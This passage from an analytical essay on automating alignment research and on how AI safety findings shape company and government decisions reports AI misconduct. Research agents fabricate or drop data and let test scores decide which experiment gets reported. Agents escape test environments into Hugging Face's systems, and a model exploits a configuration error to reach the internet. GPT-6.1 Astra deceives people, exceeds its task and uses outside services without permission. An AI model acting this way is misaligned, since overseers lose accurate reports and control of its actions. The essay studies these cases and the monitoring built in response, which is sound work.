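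*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that some of this agreement may simply reflect difficult questions, which any two competent judges might get wrong. Kohli tried to allow for difficulty and found that it explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. The effective number of judges also depends on their task. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), 32 models were worth about two votes at picking the right answer, but up to 3.8 at matching how human opinions were divided.

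None of these studies covered alignment research, where the correlation could be higher or lower and could change suddenly. A reader commenting on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a LessWrong summary of the institute's paper, compared the problem to the pricing of mortgage investments before 2008. Analysts had estimated correlations from years when house prices only rose, and their models failed together when prices fell.

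### How well reviewers catch errors

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) report the most direct test on AI-written research. They gave two AI systems research tasks and examined everything the systems did. In 7 of 40 runs of one experiment, a system used only part of the data supplied or made up its own, and some of the finished papers did not disclose this.

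Luo and colleagues also found that both systems let test results influence which experiment to report. When the researchers swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training results had the best test score, one system chose that candidate 49 per cent of the time. It had never chosen that candidate when the test score was also bad. A reader who sees only the winning experiment can't tell that the system picked it this way.

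They then had another AI model look for four kinds of flaw, some natural and some planted. The model was right 51 per cent of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74 per cent of the time when it also had the code and research logs. A later version of the study reports 54 and 82 per cent, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026).

Even the 74 per cent figure may make the checker sound more useful than it is. With the logs and code, it caught 78 per cent of the flawed projects but also flagged 30 per cent of the sound ones. At those rates, in a batch of 1,000 projects, 100 of them flawed, it would catch 78 flawed projects and wrongly flag 270 sound ones. Somebody would have to go through all 348 warnings, and fewer than a quarter would be right. The checker was an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so current models would probably do better.

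Newer models are good at finding errors in papers written by people. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 for about 30 cents a paper, and all the systems together found 93. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested systems on astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and the best found 82 to 84 per cent of general errors and 57 to 73 per cent of subtle ones. In older experiments at medical journals, human peer reviewers found about a quarter to a third of planted errors.

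All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. If the 11 systems in the main results had missed errors independently, all of them would have missed the same error about once in 6,500 times, not seven times in 100. Some overlap is natural, because some errors were harder than others and some systems were versions of the same model. But the undisclosed data in the AI-written papers was also an omission, so AI reviewers may be weakest on a kind of error that AI researchers make. Requiring logs and code with every paper, as Luo and colleagues recommend, would help reviewers catch such omissions.

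The planted errors in these tests may differ from natural ones, and Litvak did not measure false alarms. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, avoided planted errors by having 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from real human reviews and AI reviews of 82 papers. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60 per cent and the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48 per cent. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human did. Two AI reviewers also raised the same points more often than two people did (21 per cent compared with 3 per cent), so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person.

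### Three replies to the argument

Agents can work fairly safely on the many alignment failures that can be measured, which is partly why Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental work. Another LessWrong commenter, who works on verifying physical AI systems, adds that engineers can measure how many of the relevant situations they have tested, and can turn many failures into routine checks once found.

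This reply answers the objection about flawed human judgement wherever a good test exists, and the gains that Anthropic's agents made on unseen tests support it. The commenter concedes that the reply does not show whether a test is relevant to alignment or how to combine correlated results. The reply is weakest for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

A second reply is that AI can check AI's work, which is the best answer to the problem of volume. At Litvak's price, GPT-5.5 could review 1,000 papers for about $300, and it might notice unfamiliar mistakes that people would overlook. Checking is most reliable in mathematics, where ordinary software can verify each step of a formal proof and a person mainly has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Few questions about how a model will behave can be answered with a formal proof.

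AI checking helps much less with correlated errors, because a checker from the same model family as the researcher is likely to miss the same errors. It also doesn't remove the pressure to produce convincing errors, since agents could learn to please an AI reviewer instead of a human one. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of fabricated papers.

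Human research also contains errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to examine 2,500 published AI papers and found an average of 4.7 mistakes in each. When people checked a sample of 316 flagged mistakes, 263 were genuine, although many errors of this kind are slips in formulas or text that may not affect a paper's conclusions. Containing errors is therefore not a good enough reason to reject AI research. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has errors, but they are concerned that AI's errors are harder to find and more alike, which the studies of correlation support.

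People might also avoid overconfidence by trusting AI research less. A third commenter on LessWrong expects this, and thinks millions of AI-written papers might then change researchers' minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones. That would prevent some bad safety assessments but lose much of the benefit of producing research faster. But people may still trust the research too much. The policymakers and researchers in Vivalt and Coville's experiments paid too little attention to uncertainty even when they could see the confidence intervals.

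### Where speed helps most

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, divides the work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work.

Empirical research means designing and running experiments towards a given aim. Speed helps most with trying many methods and repeating the promising ones on other models. Cotton-Barratt expects AI companies to automate this work anyway, because it takes almost the same skills as making models more capable. He therefore doesn't think anyone needs to speed it up, and would rather improve the measures that AI agents will work towards.

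Designing those measures belongs to conceptual research, which also asks what alignment should mean and how to achieve it. Cotton-Barratt thinks that if AI could do conceptual research well, the alignment problem would be close to solved, because the same AI could work out how to automate everything else. But no score shows whether a new idea is progress. AI can quickly produce more ideas and objections, but people still need time to judge them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes the same problem even in more technical fields, where agents produced in a few weeks what the two researchers estimated would take months to review. David Africa, who works on alignment strategy, argues that funders should therefore spend less on people who carry out experiments and more on senior researchers with good judgement.

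Direct alignment work is engineering on a particular model, such as checking its training data or monitoring it during training. Speed is probably most valuable here when a release is close, because the work must be repeated for each model and is easy to divide among many agents. Agents could read every example in a large training set, while people might read a few hundred. Claude Sonnet 5 did this kind of work on an early version of Opus 4.8.

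Cotton-Barratt warns that developers may be better at building aligned models than at measuring alignment. If so, a company that used AI to search thousands of training methods for the best test score could end up with a less aligned model than if it had used the method its researchers thought best.

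## How safety findings change company and government decisions

A sound safety finding makes AI safer only if someone with the power to act on it does. Outsiders rarely learn how AI companies make such decisions, but OpenAI and Anthropic described several in 2026. The table lists five cases in which a company learned something worrying about its models and then changed its plans.

| What the company found | What it did | Time from finding to action | Did a rule already require a response? |
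|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking (Anthropic, by April) | Gave it only to selected partners | Within about six weeks of first use by staff | No |
| Agents had escaped a test environment (OpenAI, July) | Stopped the tests, then paused some training for two weeks | Same day as a security alert, but nearly eight weeks after the first warning signs | Not clearly |
| GPT-6 Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself (OpenAI, August) | Added monitoring and delayed the release | About a day | Yes |
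| A research model had gained limited internet access (OpenAI, September) | Paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days | Unclear | In part |
| GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people and exceeded its instructions (OpenAI, September) | Cancelled the release | Unclear | In part |

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied,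 cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model used outside services without asking permission, and that OpenAI might have announced it at a conference on 29 September.

The finding therefore arrived barely in time to affect the decision. Cancelling a product means giving up revenue, so it is stronger evidence than a promise to be careful. But OpenAI gave up less than it might seem, because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and still had a new model to sell. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

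OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main set of safety rules, describes who makes such decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI may not release a model with dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Someone has to judge what is sufficient, and the leaders who make the final decision are also responsible for the company's sales.

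The rule had more definite consequences for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August OpenAI decided that the model might reach its "Critical" level for cyberattacks, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards at that level even during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened those safeguards. It released the model on 3 September with tighter limits on advanced cybersecurity work. GPT-6 Astra never tried to attack the security systems around it in tests that tempted it to, whereas the previous model tried 56 per cent of the time.

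### The two pauses at OpenAI

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one team saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled an early part of the problem on 5 July did not know what the signs meant. On 19 July a security alert set off a wider investigation, and staff began stopping the tests the same day.

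The right people acted within a day of understanding the problem. The earlier delay of nearly eight weeks was mostly a failure to pass on and interpret what staff had already seen. More safety research would have done little to shorten that delay, but better monitoring might have helped by connecting observations that looked minor on their own.

OpenAI then built such a system. Under the rules in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated detectors watch a model's internal activity and refer anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, which makes pausing the new default when there is doubt. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, about a fifth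 as much as the work it watches.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, monitors had detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The 30-minute rule could have required staff to stop that activity, but OpenAI went further and stopped all training and testing of its most capable models. It has since automated part of the response, so the system now pauses the work if a research model reaches the internet.

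Outsiders can easily misjudge which finding led to which decision. An Associated Press story carried by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, reported on 27 September that OpenAI decided to pause training hours after it disclosed other incidents, in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI later said the pause had begun five days before that disclosure.

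Automation clearly helps with this kind of finding because an agent can do damage in minutes, no human team could read everything thousands of agents do, and a company can resume a paused training run after a false alarm. But speed is useful largely because OpenAI had decided in advance who would respond and how.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In its safety report of 7 April, Anthropic wrote that it had decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of a large increase in the model's capabilities. The main worry was that people would use it for hacking. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and others got access first so that they could look for weaknesses in their own products. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February.

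No rule forced Anthropic's leaders to make this decision. A comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the company's statement that it "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", which are Anthropic's own safety rules. Critics could conclude that the rules failed to catch a dangerous model. The commenter suggests a more charitable reading, that the danger was specific and outside what the rules were meant to cover.

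The restriction also applied only to outsiders. In a separate risk report, Anthropic says its own staff used the model heavily for coding and other work. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the company did add a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use. The review matters because a model that pursued its own goals could do harm inside the company before any customer had access to it.

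Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a more capable model in two forms. The general version, Fable 5, blocks high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while trusted partners could use Mythos 5 without those safeguards. The finding therefore delayed general access to this level of capability, and most people got it only with safeguards. That may be quite a good result for a risk of misuse, since software makers had two months to repair flaws before anyone else could use a model of this class.

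### Findings that did not stop a release

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day GPT-6 Astra was released, acknowledges that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI promised to investigate further but did not delay the release over this finding. It pointed out that the model behaved better overall, with about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of 54,000 tasks. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on being able to detect misbehaviour, which is more difficult when a model is harder to monitor.

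Public cases probably give too favourable a picture, because a company has more reason to announce a finding it acted on than one it ignored. If companies publicised every finding they acted on but only one in ten of those they ignored, five public successes and one public failure would mean ten actual failures, and companies would have acted on a third of their findings rather than five-sixths. Nobody outside the companies knows the real proportions. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents allegedly escaped test environments. That is many more than the two pauses, though some of the incidents may have been trivial or parts of the same event.

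All five cases in the table also concern a fault or ability of particular models. Most alignment research produces something more general, such as a training method or an explanation of why models deceive people, and companies do use some of it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions research, some of it by Anthropic, which found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real motives. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. This is only his account, but it is an example of a rival's published research fitting into work a company was already doing.

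### Whether a release review works like an existing letter

US cities adopted most of the successful ideas that changed a letter they already sent, but almost none of those that required a new letter. A release review may be an AI company's equivalent of the existing letter, because it already has staff, a place in the schedule and someone who must sign off. The hypothesis is that companies act more often on a finding from a release review than on an equally serious one that arrives some other way.

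OpenAI's record fits this fairly well. It acted on the results for GPT-6.1 Astra, which came from tests before a planned release. It did not act on the warning signs in May, when no procedure sent them to the right people. After creating such a procedure, it responded more firmly to a similar discovery in September. But OpenAI was also much more alert by then, and it might have paused even without the procedure.

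Mythos Preview is harder to classify. Anthropic's routine pre-release evaluations helped reveal the model's abilities, but the company's rules did not require its response. Perhaps an existing review mainly ensures that somebody notices a finding, and leaders then decide based on how alarming it is.

The comparison with cities is weak in two respects. A new wording cost a city nothing, while a company that delays a model can lose a great deal of money and its lead over competitors. Also, when a city did nothing, the old letter went out, but when a company does nothing, the new model may go out unless it needs active approval. OpenAI said in November that models must pass a safety review before each new stage, so doing nothing there would hold a model back.

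The hypothesis would be weaker if companies responded just as often to equally serious findings from outside researchers, who have no place in the release schedule. It would also be weaker if a company released a model with results as bad as those of GPT-6.1 Astra because a rival had just overtaken it, since that would suggest competition matters more than procedure.

Companies can also weaken the procedure itself. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that the world might be less safe if one careful developer stopped while the others went on. OpenAI has moved in the other direction. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for a structured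 safety argument before certain major training runs continue, though the company was still writing the framework that would require this. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that both companies were slowing some releases but neither was stopping.

### The evidence dilemma

A company can pause a training run in an afternoon and resume it a week later. Governments usually need months or years to pass a law, and repealing it can be just as hard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 countries, calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, on little evidence, their rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent harm.

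A simplified example shows how much depends on how long it takes to pass a law. Suppose a risk has a 20 per cent chance of being real. If it is, it will cause 100 units of harm, spread evenly over five years. A law would stop all further harm but cost 10 units, whether or not the risk is real. A study that settles the question takes one year, and passing the law takes two.

| Approach | Months until the rule applies | Expected total cost |
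|---|---|---|
| Never adopt a rule | – | 20 |
| Start on the law now and pass it without a study | 24 | 18 |
| Finish the study, then start on the law | 36 | 14 |
| Get an instant answer, then start on the law | 24 | 10 |
| Run the study while drafting the law, and drop the law if the risk is not real | 24 | 10 |

In this example, waiting for the study is better than legislating without it. An instant study, which AI may come close to providing, is better still. But a government gets the same benefit from an ordinary one-year study if it drafts the law in the meantime, though it will sometimes draft a law it doesn't need. Halving the time it takes to pass a law would also have the same benefit.

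If the chance of disaster is above one in three, it is better to pass the law without a study than to finish the study first. People can therefore reason correctly and still disagree about whether to wait, because they differ on how likely a disaster is. The example also optimistically assumes that the study gives the right answer and that legislators follow it.

The *International AI Safety Report* discusses partial solutions that resemble the last row. One is to agree in advance on measures that take effect when particular evidence appears. Another is to require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. OpenAI's response to the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra is an example of the first, except that the company wrote the rule, took the measurements and judged the result itself.

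### Two views of evidence-based AI policy

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) want governments to rely much more on scientific evidence and to pass policies that produce it, which suggests that a government that knows little should begin with those policies. They recommend encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring them to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring the harm that models do after release, and legally protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith.

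Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof can itself bias policy. Companies choose much of what the public learns about their models. Researchers study easily measured harms more than other harms, and a danger without precedent leaves no data until it happens. The paper also describes how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence.

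The history of tobacco and fossil fuels is a good reason to be suspicious of calls for more research, but it doesn't show that every such call is insincere, because in both cases the danger proved real. A fair test would also include fears that further research dispelled and rules that governments were right not to pass.

The two papers agree on much in practice. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulators, most of which would make companies reveal more or help others study AI risks. The papers disagree mainly about what should happen while the evidence is incomplete, particularly whether developers must prove that a model is safe or the government must prove that it is dangerous. Missing evidence delays the model in the first case and lets it through in the second.

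Who bears the burden of proof also determines who gains from faster research. A developer that needs approval has a strong incentive to produce safety research quickly, and perhaps to produce research that reaches a favourable conclusion. A regulator that must prove danger needs fast research of its own and access to the models. Opponents of a rule who only want delay can keep asking for more evidence as fast as AI can supply it. It would help to ask them beforehand what result would change their minds.

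California offers the best example of a commissioned evidence review shaping an AI law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made large developers responsible for preventing catastrophic harm, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended greater transparency and incident reporting. The legislature then passed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires both, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law already affects what companies publish. For instance, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices comply with it.

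The experts' report probably influenced the law, since the sponsor revised his bill to follow it. But Newsom had asked for the advice and could expect a new bill the following year, so the report had a reader and a use from the start, much like the reviews that Australian agencies commissioned. The new bill also required less of companies, which made it easier to pass. Finishing the report in two weeks instead of nine months might not have brought the law forward much, because the legislature had its own calendar.

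### Congress and the president in autumn 2026

By 4 December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and allow the government to block dangerous ones, but their other requirements differ.

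Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. This may be partly because nobody yet knows which test results reliably show that a very capable model is safe. Evaluations under the act could help supply the missing evidence. More complete research might therefore improve the bill, but research alone would not give it a majority.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress took nearly the opposite approach, letting the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The main obstacle here looks like disagreement over the burden of proof, because supporters of the two bills could accept the same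 studies and still disagree about who should bear the risk of a mistake.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Limiting that growth would require good measurements of progress, which METR's study of Anthropic suggests are possible but imprecise. Political agreement is probably harder to get, since the draft has only one Republican supporter. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A company that releases a new model every three months would release six in that time, regardless of what researchers found in the first week.

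The November elections changed the prospects for these proposals more than any single study is likely to have done, mainly because Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judges that AI decided few votes but that strong legislation has become much more likely. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), describes AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates talking about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Those subjects are rather different from the deception and loss of control that most alignment researchers study, so a Congress that wants to act on AI may not act on those researchers' findings first.

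Any bill still needs President Donald Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. In September, Trump called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Reuters reported that by early November he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

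The change of tone could be a response to the year's incidents, the election or neither. The stated objection is more informative. Another paper on deceptive models is unlikely to persuade someone who opposes regulation because of China. Research on how much a particular rule would slow American companies, or on whether China would accept similar limits, addresses the objection directly. AI could produce this analysis quickly, but the answer depends partly on secret plans and future negotiations, which a review of published studies can't determine.

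Governments can also act without a new law. California's suit against OpenAI uses existing courts and officials to seek an order that would require safeguards. Axios reports that the White House learned of the delay to GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI chose to tell it. Both routes are faster than Congress, but lawsuits usually come after something has gone wrong, and disclosure like OpenAI's depends on the company's goodwill.

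### Whether research changes legislators' minds on AI

The most relevant experiment tested whether evidence gets legislators' attention. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff and an AI policy organisation emailed more than 7,300 US state legislators about AI. They randomly varied whether the email emphasised expert information or a story, and tracked which legislators followed up. Stories attracted about as much interest as expert information.

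The study measured legislators' interest, not their beliefs or votes, and it came before most of them had much experience of AI. Evidence could still affect decisions, since a legislator may open an email for the story and later vote because of the facts. But the study suggests that a large supply of AI-written briefings would compete for attention with anything that makes a good story. The agents that broke into Hugging Face make a very good story, which may be part of the reason incidents seem to move politicians more than papers do.

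No study seems to have measured yet whether using AI-made evidence reviews changes a government's decisions. The British comparison of reviews written with and without AI did not cover what the departments did afterwards.
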